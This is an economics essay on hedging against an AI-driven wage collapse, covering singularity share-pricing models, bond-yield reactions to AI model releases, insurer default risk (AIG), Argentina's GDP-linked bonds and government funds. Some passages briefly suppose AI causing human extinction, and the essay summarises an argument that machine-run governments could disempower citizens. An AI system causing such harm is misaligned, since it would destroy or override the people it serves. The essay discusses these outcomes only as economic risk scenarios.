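A = 0.905 × [1 − p + p × (1 − x) × 3.16 × G]

p is the yearly chance of a singularity, x is the chance that a singularity kills everyone, and G is the growth in the share's dividend, 3.2 or 1.2. The 0.905 combines the household's impatience with ordinary growth of 2% a year. A is the value today of next year's dividend, relative to this year's dividend. The first formula adds up the value of the dividends from all future years.

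With a 1% yearly chance and no risk of extinction, A is about 0.930 for other shares, which gives a price of 13.3 times the dividend. For AI shares the formula gives about 76, which is far too high because it applies the same 3.2-fold rise in their dividends to every later singularity. Their dividends would rise only about 2.1-fold in the second one, since AI shares would already pay a third of all dividends. An exact calculation, which follows the shares from one singularity to the next, gives 26.5.

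| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | None | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | None | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

At a 1% yearly chance of a singularity, a dollar of dividends costs twice as much if it comes from an AI company. Under the same assumptions, a claim that paid $1 if the singularity came next year would cost about 2.8 cents. The 35-year-old would therefore pay about $22,400 a year for $800,000 of cover, compared with the fair price of $8,000.

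The risk of extinction lowers the premium because nobody would be left to collect the dividends. If the yearly chance of a singularity were 1% and a fifth of singularities killed everyone, the yearly chance of a singularity in which the hedge was useful would be only 0.8%.

The premium also depends on the household being unable to buy the private shares. If it could buy them, it could hedge completely, and its consumption would rise by 50% along with everyone else's. By the paper's formula, AI shares would then cost about 9.1 times their dividends and other shares about 8.8 times, so the premium would nearly vanish.

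As evidence, *Hedging the Singularity* points out that the Nasdaq index, which has many technology companies, has gained roughly 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. That fits the model, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that investors expect technology companies to earn more. The paper acknowledges that part of the gap comes from profit growth and that the S&P 500 also contains many AI companies.

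More fundamentally, the marginal investor might not lose from AI, though the model assumes they would. Rich and older people own most American shares, and many of them have little future wage income to lose. If their spending would rise after a singularity, they have no reason to pay extra for protection against one, and AI shares could be a cheap hedge for workers.

### Infinite prices, and a household that would rather block AI

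With more extreme numbers, the model gives no finite price. Suppose a singularity multiplies output by ten but cuts the household's share to a twentieth. The household's consumption halves, so a dollar is worth 16 times as much to it, and AI dividends rise about 21-fold. Even if the yearly chance of a singularity is 0.5%, with a 5% risk of extinction, A is about 2.4. Each year's dividend is then worth more today than the one before it, so the sum of all future dividends is infinite.

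No real share can have an infinite price, because buyers would run out of money first. The result means that a household this frightened would want more of the hedge at any price, so the model can't describe a market in balance. By the same formula, even shares of companies unrelated to AI would have no finite price, which suggests that the assumptions are too extreme.

The paper also asks whether a household that can't buy insurance would want AI development to continue. In this version, a singularity has a 70% chance of more than doubling the household's consumption and a 30% chance of cutting it by a quarter. The household can block AI permanently by giving up 1% of its consumption every year. If its coefficient of risk aversion is 10, it chooses to block AI, even though the winners would gain enough to compensate the losers. If it could buy the private shares, its consumption would rise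 by 50% in either case, and it would let AI go ahead. Some opposition to AI may therefore be a rational response to a risk that people can't insure against.

Chen explains in the preface that Proposition 3, the general version of this result, is wrong as written and holds only if there is no risk of extinction. None of the testing agents noticed the error. The numerical example includes a 5% risk of extinction and gives extinction a score of zero. Every level of consumption has a negative score in this model, so the household treats extinction as better than any life it could lead. When the calculation is repeated without extinction, the household still blocks AI. But with a risk aversion of 4, the figure behind the share prices, it would let AI go ahead. The argument therefore applies to very cautious people, or to people who would lose much more than a quarter of their consumption.

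A government could replace the missing insurance by taxing AI owners after a singularity and giving the money to the household. The model assumes that larger transfers waste a larger share of the money. If the tax is 30% and the government wastes 27% of what it raises, then in the extreme case, where output rises tenfold, the household would consume 3.5 times as much as before the singularity, instead of half as much. If the household expected such a transfer, it would also have less need to hedge, which would lower the price of AI shares. A large enough transfer would make the price finite again.

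The paper concludes that very fast growth makes even wasteful transfers worthwhile. But by its formula, the same tax would also work in the milder case, turning the household's 25% loss into a gain of about 5%. The formula leaves out any effect of the tax on investment.

### What fast growth should do to interest rates

Share prices depend both on which companies profit from AI and on how investors value having money after AI arrives. A safe government bond pays the same amount whichever companies profit, so its price is clearer evidence of how investors value that money. A bond's yield, the interest rate a buyer earns by holding it, falls when its price rises.

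Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, used bond yields to ask whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. (The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what people know.) They start from a standard formula:

r = ρ + σ × g

Here r is the interest rate after inflation and g is the growth of consumption. The term ρ measures how much people discount the future, including the chance that they won't be alive to see it, and σ measures how strongly they prefer steady spending. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 2% a year goes with an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% a year goes with a rate of 31%. A 5% yearly risk of extinction would add about 5 percentage points through ρ. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or think they may not live to spend the money, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest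 rates.

The interest rate after inflation on 30-year US government bonds was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded from this that investors did not expect transformative AI, whether good or disastrous, within 30 years. If investors were wrong, anyone who recognized the mistake could profit by betting that rates would rise.

Some evidence supports the link between growth and interest rates. In data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates (rates after inflation) tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Because the periods overlap, the data contain far fewer independent cases than they seem to. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), a more formal analysis, found a similar pattern in forecasts covering 89 countries.

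A low interest rate is weaker evidence against explosive growth than the jump from 3% to 31% suggests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that growth of 30% a year will start in 20 years and last for ten. The same formula then gives a 30-year rate today of about 3.3%, compared with 3% without that chance. A 50% chance would raise it only to about 5.1%. A bond's payout is worth very little in a future where everyone is rich, so nearly all of the bond's price comes from futures in which growth stays ordinary. Low yields show that investors don't consider explosive growth close to certain, but they could easily be giving it a 10% chance.

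Uncertainty can also push rates down. If growth varies around its average with variance V, the formula becomes

r = ρ + σ × g − ½ × σ² × V

With σ at 2 and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the last term lowers the rate by 2 points, because people who fear a bad outcome save more, like the investor in the first table who would pay $1.15 for a safe dollar. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this effect. They also say rates might not rise if people cared only about how their spending compared with other people's, or if new products kept extra money as useful as before.

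Inequality matters most for a worker. If only a small group expects to become rich, everyone else still has good reason to save. Chow and colleagues reply that rich people's choices have more influence on financial markets, and that growth of 30% a year could not happen without benefits across the economy. The second part of that reply fails if wages collapse while the economy grows rapidly.

By the end of March 2026, the 30-year real rate had reached 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. In a 2026 Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin called that normal by historical standards and far below what 30% growth would imply. He also said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected 5% growth.

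Companies' borrowing to build data centres may also be pushing up interest rates. A Reuters columnist thinks AI investment, which Goldman Sachs expects to total $7.6 trillion over five years, is influencing bond markets more than the oil shock of 2026. According to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025 and risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. This spending suggests that their managers, at least, expect a great deal from AI.

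### What bonds did when new models came out

Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that yields on US government bonds fall when AI companies release major models. Yields should instead rise if good news about AI makes investors expect faster growth. The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released such models. Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. A fall of that size raises the price of a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end by about 3%.

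Thirty dates is a small sample, and many other things move bond prices, so Andrews and Farboodi checked how often such a fall would happen by chance. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with as many dates per year as the real releases. For ten-year bonds, a change as extreme as the real one came up less than 1% of the time when measured from 15 trading days before a date to 15 days after, and 4% of the time with 30 days on each side. In a second test, they kept the real pattern of dates but shifted the bond data by up to 199 trading days in either direction. The figures were then 4% for the 15-day window and 19% for the 30-day window.

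Because the study covered many bonds, some would probably show a large change by luck. After a correction for this, the figures for the shorter period were 3.9% in the first test and 8% in the second. For the longer period they were 13.2% and 15%, too high for most economists to accept as evidence. So there is fairly good evidence of a fall around the releases, but it is less clear that the fall lasts.

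The type of news seems to matter too. Andrews and Farboodi used the forecasting site Metaculus to see whether people expected general AI sooner or later after each release. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases that brought the forecast forward, but not around the 13 that pushed it back. The S&P 500 and the shares of the chip maker Nvidia showed no consistent movement around either group. This is a little surprising because Borri and colleagues found that the companies most exposed to AI outperformed the least exposed around major releases.

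Under the standard formula, the fall in yields would mean that each release led investors to lower their forecast of annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of probability. It is hard to see why better AI models would make investors so much gloomier about growth or so much less worried about extinction. Andrews and Farboodi also find these figures surprisingly large and consider several other explanations.

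### Why good news about AI might lower yields

One explanation is that the people who set bond prices expect to lose from AI. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the summary of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, who modelled an economy in which AI can do most human work. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. As Andrews and Farboodi explain, AI moves wealth towards people who hold risky assets. If the people who buy safe bonds miss out on those gains, or their pay becomes less valuable, they will accept a lower return for safety.

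The result depends on the details of the model. In an earlier model, presented in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) assumed that the share of automated work each household controlled would depend on its wealth when the technology arrived. Interest rates in that model rose substantially before then.

Maresca's newer model also gives a different cost of hedging with shares from Chen's model in *Hedging the Singularity*. In Maresca's model, the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets rises from 6% a year to over 20%, so a worker who bought shares would be well paid for holding them. In Chen's model, households want AI shares for protection and bid up their price, so a worker who buys them accepts a lower return.

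PIMCO, a large bond manager, also thinks fear for jobs could make households save more. It tracked the real interest rate that investors expected for a five-year period starting five years later. That rate rose by about 1 percentage point overall since January 2023, but its changes on the 43 days when, by PIMCO's count, AI companies released major models added up to a fall of about 1 point. PIMCO argues that AI could be good for bonds over the next several years. As a bond manager, it has an interest in that conclusion.

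Other economists think extra saving by the rich could lower interest rates. If AI mainly enriches people who save much of any extra income, some of those savings will go into bonds. This could happen without anyone's pay falling.

In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung and Paron argue that growth makes the government a safer borrower. With the economist Hanno Lustig, they used official budget estimates to show that growth affects tax revenue much more than spending. If annual productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower over a decade, the government would collect $572 billion less, but its mandatory spending (on programmes such as Social Security) would fall by only $43 billion. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would make the existing debt worth $1.3 trillion more. With an extra 0.5 points, federal debt would reach about 124% of GDP in 2055, instead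 of 172%.

They estimate that the 0.1-point increase would lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points if investors took full account of it, though the article's fine print gives a fall of 1.01 points. Either figure is far larger than the falls around model releases, so a slight rise in expected growth after each release would be enough to explain them. Andrews and Farboodi looked for direct signs that investors had come to see the government as safer, but the price of insurance against a US government default hardly moved around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

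Kung and Paron's calculation would also be a poor guide to a wage collapse, because it assumes that tax revenue grows with the economy as it has in the past. Much of that revenue comes from taxes on pay, so if output grew while wages fell, the government could collect less unless it taxed capital more heavily. Kung and Paron mention a different political risk, that Congress would respond to higher revenue by cutting taxes, as it did in the early 2000s.

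All of these explanations assume that new AI models lower yields, but Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that this depends on which models are counted. The yield on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around the release of 24 closed models, which their makers keep private, and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around the release of 23 open ones, which anyone can download and modify. With both kinds together, the effect was close to zero.

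The two kinds of model use similar technology, so a general belief that AI is good or bad for growth can't easily explain the difference. Investors may think that open models spread the gains more widely, which would fit the idea that interest rates depend partly on who gets the gains. Open models may also lead more companies to borrow and invest. But the rise around open releases was harder to distinguish from chance in some tests, and Björkegren found no consistent difference between releases that brought forecasts of general AI forward and those that pushed them back. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open, yields still fell around releases that brought the forecasts forward, though the evidence was weaker.

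Over a longer period, AI looks like a small influence. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) studied the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Many estimates of it have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020. In the three-day periods around AI releases, their four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the overall rise and Federal Reserve meetings explained none of it, leaving a remainder that Christensen and Rudebusch call a puzzle.

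We can't determine from these studies what cover against a wage collapse would cost. A safe bond pays whether or not wages collapse, so a rise in its price could mean that investors fear a collapse more, or that they are saving more for another reason. Prices in a liquid market for claims that paid only after a collapse would help us distinguish between these explanations. Without such a market, the plausible cost of cover against a 5% risk ranges from about one cent to 20 cents per dollar of payout.

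### Betting on higher interest rates

Someone who accepts Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's argument might try to hedge by betting against long-term bonds. The simplest way is to borrow a bond, sell it, and hope to buy it back later at a lower price. An inflation-protected bond that makes a single payment in 30 years would lose about 48% of its price if its real interest rate jumped from 2.75% to 5%. To make $800,000 from that fall, the 35-year-old would have to bet against about $1.7 million of these bonds, which no lender would allow on savings of $100,000.

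A bigger problem is that the bet could lose money in the future she fears. Interest rates should rise if most people expect to be richer, but then her pay would probably be rising too, and she wouldn't need the money. Rates should also rise if people expect extinction, but then she would have little time to spend her profit. If AI enriches a few owners while displaced workers save whatever they can, rates could fall, as they do in Maresca's newer model. A drop from 2.75% to 1% would raise the bond's price by 67%. Even a $100,000 bet against it would then lose about $67,000, two-thirds of her savings, while her pay was falling.

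The 30-year real rate rose from about 1.6% in January 2023, when *AGI and the EMH* came out, to 2.75% by March 2026. People who made this bet when the paper came out had a profit of roughly a fifth of the amount they bet. But if the studies of model releases are right, news about AI mostly lost them money, and their profit came from something else.

Long-term bonds would be the better hedge if a collapse lowered interest rates, though still a small one. The same drop to 1% would turn her $100,000 into about $167,000, and that gain of about $67,000 would cover only a twelfth of the $800,000 she could lose.

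Many households already have a bet on higher rates through their fixed-rate mortgage. The borrower keeps paying the old rate if rates rise and can often refinance if they fall, though a lender may refuse if her pay has just halved.

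## Who could sell the cover, and would they pay?

A price of one cent or 20 cents per dollar of cover is based on the seller paying in full, but a seller made poorer by a wage collapse might fail when the claims arrive.

The claims would far exceed reinsurers' capital. The American labour force has about 170 million people. Many earn less than the 35-year-old or are closer to retirement, so this estimate assumes that workers need an average of $400,000 of cover, half as much as she does. The total is $68 trillion. The world's reinsurers have less than $1 trillion of capital, which is under $6,000 for each American worker.

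Paying an income instead of a lump sum would spread the cost over time. If average pay fell by half from $60,000, replacing the loss would take about $5.1 trillion a year. Insurers couldn't pay that either, but the people who gain from AI might be able to. In the simple economy described earlier, owners' income rises from $40 to $170, and $30 of that would restore workers' pay.

### Who would be richer after a collapse?

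AI companies and their owners are the natural sellers, because they would owe the money when they were richest. They would also collect premiums in the years when AI disappointed investors and they most needed cash. Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion would be worth $5 trillion after a collapse in wages. It could promise $800,000 each to 1.25 million workers, pay out the $1 trillion, and still be worth four times as much as before. If the yearly risk of a collapse were 1%, fair premiums would total $10 billion a year. Such a promise would also let the public share in the gains on private stakes like those in *Hedging the Singularity*.

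Nobody knows which AI companies will succeed, and one that sold cover and then lost to a rival would owe the money without having made the profits. Buying a little cover from every AI company would help, unless most of the gains went to customers or to companies that don't exist yet. A dominant AI company could also influence whether it had to pay. If the contracts paid out when employment fell below 50% of adults, the company might find it profitable to stop automating when employment reached 51%.

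Investors who doubt wages will collapse would sell cover cheaply, but they have no reason to own assets that would do well in a collapse. A sceptic who owns office buildings and lends to law firms would probably be poorer after one, so his promise to pay is worth little unless he hands over the money in advance, as in Hanson's plan.

Ordinary insurers would probably be poorer too. They invest premiums in bonds and mortgages, and many borrowers would default if their pay halved.

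How a wage collapse would affect a government's budget depends on what it taxes. Suppose it collects $22 in the simple economy by taxing wages at 30% and owners' income at 10%. After the collapse it would collect $26, because revenue from owners would rise by more than revenue from wages fell. To maintain its old spending and replace the $30 workers lost, it would have to raise the tax rate on owners from 10% to about 25%. If output stayed at $100 while wages halved, the rate would have to be about 61%. A country that buys its AI from abroad might have few owners to tax, though its government could own foreign shares through a sovereign fund.

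### What happened to AIG

Wrong-way risk is the danger that a debtor gets weaker as its debt grows. Guidelines for banks from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) describe a "specific" form, in which the nature of the deal makes the debtor more likely to default as it owes more. There is also a general form, in which the debt and the debtor's finances both depend on the state of the economy. An insurer that sold a lot of wage cover would face both forms.

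American International Group (AIG), which had $1.06 trillion of assets at the end of 2007, shows how this can ruin a very large company. One division sold credit default swaps, contracts that compensate the buyer if a bond isn't repaid. ThinkAdvisor's *What Greenberg Might Have Said* (2008), which gives the views of AIG's former chief executive, puts one group of these swaps at $80.3 billion in June 2008. Of that, $57.8 billion covered securities containing subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit). Lowy Institute's *New data how global financial crisis began* quotes the head of the division, Joseph Cassano, as saying in August 2007 that he could hardly imagine "losing one dollar in any of those transactions".

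Meanwhile AIG was making a second bet on housing. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) explains that its life insurance companies lent out securities in return for cash. They had to return the cash at short notice, but had put 65% of it into investments that depended on house prices and on borrowers repaying their debts. When house prices fell, AIG owed more on the swaps while its investments lost value. Buyers of the swaps demanded collateral, and the firms that had borrowed AIG's securities wanted their cash back. AIG returned $5.2 billion to these firms on September 15, 2008 alone, and the government rescued AIG the next day.

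By then, the two businesses had lost about $50 billion between them. The government eventually made as much as $182.3 billion available to AIG. AIG's executives had insisted that the mortgage investments would pay off if everyone waited, but McDonald and Paulson tracked the investments to October 2014 and found that some had permanently lost part of their value.

The swaps came to about 0.1% of the $68 trillion in cover that American workers would need. Cassano's confidence also shows a risk in buying cover from sceptics, because a seller who is sure he will never have to pay has little reason to set money aside.

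### Making sure the money is there

One remedy is collateral, which the seller hands over as the claim becomes more valuable. At a fair price, $800,000 of cover against a 5% risk is worth about $40,000. If traders later put the chance at 20%, the cover is worth $160,000, and the seller must hand over another $120,000. If the seller then fails, the 35-year-old keeps the collateral and can use it to buy the same cover from someone else.

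Adding collateral as the risk rises works if the risk rises slowly. If the chance of a collapse jumped from 20% to near certainty in a month, the seller would have to find another $640,000 at once. Even the rise from 5% to 20% would require $120 billion for a million policies like hers, five times the cash that borrowers of AIG's securities demanded in the second half of September 2008. Sellers would have to keep large amounts in assets they could sell quickly, which earn less, so they would charge more for the cover. The collateral also has to keep its value in a collapse, which rules out mortgage bonds.

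A second remedy is to trade through a clearing house, which becomes the seller to every buyer and the buyer to every seller. It collects collateral from both sides every day, and its members pay into a shared fund in case one of them fails. Suppose 20 members have each paid in $1 billion. The fund can cover one member that fails owing $10 billion, but if a wage collapse leaves all 20 owing that much, it can pay only ten cents on the dollar.

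The safest remedy is to fund the claims in full, as Hanson's split and the prediction markets do, but this ties up a lot of money. If investors wanted an extra 1% a year for locking up $800,000, the 35-year-old would pay $8,000 a year for that alone, as much as the fair premium at a 1% risk. Investors in Hanson's plan might accept less, since they would keep the fund's returns if no collapse came. But backing the full $68 trillion would take four-fifths of the $85 trillion of assets that baby boomers own.

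### What would the payout buy?

A seller can pay every dollar it promised and still leave the worker poor if the economy has changed enough. Suppose national income in dollars grows by 30% a year for ten years, to 13.8 times its present level. Machine-made goods keep their present prices, so people can buy 13.8 times as many of them. Nobody can make more land, so its price rises in line with income. If land accounts for 20% of the consumer price index, the index rises to about 3.6 times its present level.

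The table compares three contracts that each promise the 35-year-old $800,000 at today's values and pay out after the ten years.

| Payout | Amount paid | Machine-made goods it buys, compared with $800,000 today | Land it buys, compared with $800,000 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in dollars | $800,000 | The same | 7% |
| Linked to consumer prices | $2.85 million | 3.6 times as much | 26% |
| Fixed share of national income | $11.0 million | 13.8 times as much | The same |

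If machines made goods so cheaply that their prices fell by 90%, the fixed $800,000 would buy ten times as many goods as today, but still only 7% as much land. It would therefore be generous for someone who owned her home and of very little use to someone hoping to buy one in a big city.

Linking the payout to prices protects the average household's standard of living, but displaced workers may not spend like the average household. If the 35-year-old spent half her income on rent, and her rent rose with land prices, the cost of her previous standard of living would rise 7.4-fold. The price-linked payout would cover about half of that cost.

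A payout set as a share of national income protects her best. The $11.0 million would be the same fraction of the economy as $800,000 is now, so sellers whose incomes had grown with the economy could afford it. By the earlier formula, with a risk aversion of 2, a dollar matters only 1/190 as much to someone whose spending has risen 13.8-fold. For such a seller, paying $11.0 million would be about a fourteenth of the sacrifice that paying $800,000 would be today. An insurer holding bonds that pay fixed dollar amounts could not sell this contract safely, but an AI company could if it was one of the winners.

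Fast growth also reduces the value of late payouts. If the economy grows 30% a year, a fixed payout that arrives a year late is worth 23% less relative to national income.

### Argentina's disputed growth figure

Argentina promised to pay investors according to its economic growth, and the two sides have been in court for years over how to measure that growth. In 2005 and 2010 it gave creditors new securities in exchange for debts it had stopped paying. Some of these pay out when GDP is above a set path and has grown faster than a set rate that year. The euro version had a face value of €18.9 billion and runs until 2035. In the main English case, *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another*, the judge reports that payments had totalled about $10 billion (Picken, 2023).

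For 2013, the contract required a payment only if growth exceeded 3.2%. In March 2014, Argentina's statistics office switched from 1993 to 2004 prices for measuring GDP and adopted newer methods. On the new basis, the economy had grown by 2.93% in 2013, and the government decided it owed nothing. By the old method, growth was about 4.9%, according to figures in Palladian Partners' *Application Notice* (2026), a court filing by the investors.

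The contract had anticipated a switch and said how to adjust the GDP path:

adjusted GDP path = original path × (GDP on the new basis ÷ GDP on the old basis)

The two sides disagreed about which year's GDP figures to use in the fraction. Argentina's lawyers wanted to calculate it once, for 2012, and apply it to every later year. That would have left the hurdle at 3.2%, above growth of 2.93%. The investors wanted a new fraction for each year, which in effect compares the hurdle with growth measured the old way. Picken agreed with the investors, so Argentina had to keep calculating GDP by a method it had abandoned.

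Steptoe's *Argentina, Crystallex and the UK* describes the €1.33 billion judgment as based on allegations that Argentina manipulated its figures. But Picken decided only what the wording meant, and declined to rule on bad faith. Argentina also had good reasons for the switch. The International Monetary Fund thought the old figures overstated GDP and had pressed Argentina for years to replace them. An honest improvement in the statistics can therefore lead to the same dispute as manipulation.

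Argentina did not promptly pay the investors who won a judgment against it. Britain's Supreme Court refused to hear Argentina's appeal in October 2024, and Buenos Aires Times' *Argentina rejected by UK Supreme Court in US$1.5-billion bond case* reported that the country had 45 days to pay. According to Palladian Partners, the investors' trustee received about €314 million under a bank's letter of credit, and the debt still stood at €1.54 billion in June 2025. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds press US courts to recognise UK judgement* describes an attempt to collect from Argentina's assets in the United States.

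The dispute has since moved to later years. A court order required Argentina to publish GDP on the old basis from 2014 onwards. Palladian Partners allege that the new series starts from a 2013 figure more than 12.5% below the one the court accepted, which would imply a deep recession in 2013 that nobody noticed. By Argentina's figures, it owes nothing for any year from 2014 to 2024, but the investors say it owes payments for at least three of those years. They say Argentina won't release the statistics office's working files and defends the new series as the most accurate available. Maza (2026), in *Tras cerrar el capítulo holdouts, el Gobierno queda frente a frente*, reported that the dispute was still open in June 2026.

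Holders of the dollar version, which has much the same terms, have had less success. Argentina's law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, reported in *SC Obtains Win Republic Argentina 650 Million Dispute Over GDP Linked Securities* that a New York judge had thrown out a $650 million claim for 2013. The contract restricted lawsuits by individual investors. The hedge funds behind the claim sued again in January 2026, after meeting conditions that included getting holders of at least 25% of the securities to write to the trustee, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hedge Funds Revive Dispute Over Argentina GDP-Linked Securities* (2026). The trustee is pursuing its own case over at least $5 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Argentina Fails to Stop Suit Over GDP-Linked Securities Payments* (2025). Hedge funds can organize such a campaign, but a laid-off worker could hardly recruit a quarter of the other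 policyholders.

A wage contract sold by a government would have the same weakness, because the government would also publish the wage index. The contract could name an outside body to calculate the index and settle disputes by a fixed date. Quick settlement would matter even more than it did for Argentina's investors, whose payment for 2013 fell due in December 2014. If an economy grew by 30% a year during an 11-year delay, a fixed payout would lose more than 94% of its value relative to national income, and courts don't usually award the 30% interest needed to make up for that.

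### Could a government keep or cancel the payout?

A government can also keep the money without breaking its promise, for example by taxing payouts at 50%. Or it could seize the AI companies before they pay the workers they insured. Shareholders can lose in a seizure too. Argentina nationalized the oil company YPF more than a decade ago, and former shareholders who said this harmed them won $16.1 billion in a New York court. An appeals court reversed the award in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Argentina Gets $16 Billion US Judgment Tossed on Appeal* (2026). The case closed in October, though The Rio Times' *YPF Oil Group Case Closed, US$16.1B Voided* (2026) notes that a petition to the US Supreme Court remains.

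Rich countries have also cancelled promises. Many American contracts once guaranteed payment in gold, to protect lenders if the dollar lost value. Congress cancelled those clauses in 1933, just before the dollar lost about 40% of its value in gold, so they failed when lenders needed them. The Supreme Court upheld the cancellation for private contracts. Wage cover might be safer if most voters held it, because cancelling it would then be unpopular. If only a few thousand people had bought it, politicians could easily portray them as speculators who had profited from a disaster.

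Hanson has made the best-known argument that property rights would survive even if machines did nearly all the work. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he argues that machines would need laws and contracts to deal with one another. If they shared those institutions with people, taking people's property would undermine rules the machines also relied on. He compares people to today's pensioners, who produce little but keep their savings.

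Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and their colleagues are much less optimistic in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments look after citizens partly because they need their work and taxes. A government that could get its revenue from AI companies and staff its offices and armies with machines would have less reason to protect ordinary people's interests, including their property.

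Hanson's comparison has a weakness. Pensioners vote, and most workers expect to become pensioners one day, but the owners of AI companies don't expect to become displaced bookkeepers. His argument is stronger for assets that powerful people also hold. A single law could cancel a special contract between workers and AI companies, but it would be hard to cancel a worker's shares in an index fund without threatening everyone else's. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual process, so even if they are right, a payout in the first few years after a collapse might be fairly safe.

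### Futures in which nobody collects

If AI killed everyone, no contract would pay, and a buyer's other investments would be equally useless to her. A high risk of extinction might lead her to save less, but she can ignore it when deciding how to divide her savings between wage cover and other investments, such as bonds.

The buyer can't ignore futures in which people survive but nobody honours the contract. Suppose the cover would be worthless in a fifth of collapses. Its fair price falls by a fifth whether that is because everyone has died or because courts refuse to enforce the contracts. But she has an unmet need only if the courts refuse, because she is then alive and earning half her old pay, with no payout. More of the same cover wouldn't help her then, but a paid-off home or savings in another country might.

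## Could governments hold the hedge for their citizens?

Most workers have too little saved to buy a useful hedge, and private sellers of cover might fail when claims arrive. A government could help with both problems. It can borrow on behalf of people who have no savings, hold shares through a crash that would force a laid-off worker to sell, and include everyone, which removes adverse selection. But its own budget needs a hedge, because a collapse in wages would reduce its tax revenue and increase the benefits it owes.

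*Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income* (Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger, 2025) estimates that each extra percentage point of unemployment costs governments 0.27% of GDP in benefits in Germany and Belgium, 0.04% in the United States and 0.02% in Britain. At those rates, ten extra points would cost Germany 2.7% of GDP and the United States 0.4%. The US figure is low because the government would pay unemployed workers so little.

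They also calculated that if AI added more than 1 percentage point a year to growth for a decade, every country they studied could afford up to 20 extra points of unemployment. But their formula in effect counts all the extra output as tax revenue. If taxes take 40% of output, a decade of that growth would bring in about 4% of GDP, while 20 extra points of unemployment would cost Germany 5.4%.

The formula also assumes that revenue grows with GDP, whoever receives the income. But in the simple economy, with the tax rates used earlier, revenue would fall from $22 to $16 if AI halved wages before output grew.

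### Buying assets now or taxing the winners later

If output doubles while wages halve, owners receive $170, and the government needs about 18% of that to replace the $30 workers have lost. It could buy 18% of the country's capital beforehand. In ordinary years the stake would earn about $7, which would help pay the interest on any money borrowed to buy it. After the collapse it would earn $30 without any change in the law. Or the government could wait until the collapse and then take another 18% of owners' income in tax.

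Waiting costs the government nothing today. Buying shares at a fair price doesn't make it poorer either, but if it borrows to buy them, it has to repay the loans even if the shares fall. If it borrowed $1 trillion and the shares lost half their value, it would owe $1 trillion and hold shares worth $500 billion. A tax also has a drawback, because owners who expect it may invest less. But in Andrew Chen's model, even very wasteful transfers can be worthwhile if growth is fast enough.

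A government could also pass the tax law in advance. The United States already takes 21% of companies' taxable profits, which works much like a non-voting stake in all of them. Congress could make that rate rise automatically if the labour share fell below, say, 45%. This would give the government something like a claim on owners that pays out only if the labour share falls that far, with no premium to pay, though a later Congress could repeal it.

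A large fund takes decades to build, whereas a tax can reach every company in the country within a year or two. If wages collapsed in the early 2030s, most of the money would therefore have to come from taxes.

Autor and Thompson prefer ownership partly because they think it would last longer. A universal basic income needs voters' support every year, while shareholders already have a right to their dividends. That argument is stronger for shares in people's own names than for a state fund. Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money, has more than $89 billion and paid each resident $1,000 in 2025, according to the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a US Senate bill. A 4% return on the fund would be worth about $4,800 a resident, but legislators spend much of its yearly payout on public services.

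A government can also own capital abroad more easily than it can tax it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that taxing capital would become much harder after full automation. Machines wear out, so owners can move their capital by building the next ones somewhere else. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. At a 5% return, it takes around a decade of new investment before she has twice as much in the other country. At a 100% return, it takes a year. Factories that need no workers could also go almost anywhere, including international waters and space.

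A share in the company that owns those factories would still pay its holder wherever the factories moved. But the country they moved to could tax the profits first, or refuse to let foreign governments collect them.

### Who would own everything?

The tax problem is part of a larger argument about inequality. In 2013, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Patel, a podcaster, think he was wrong about the past, because machines needed people to use them. As the rich accumulated machines, the return on each one fell and wages rose. They argue that if robots can work without people, this check on inequality disappears, and nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of capital.

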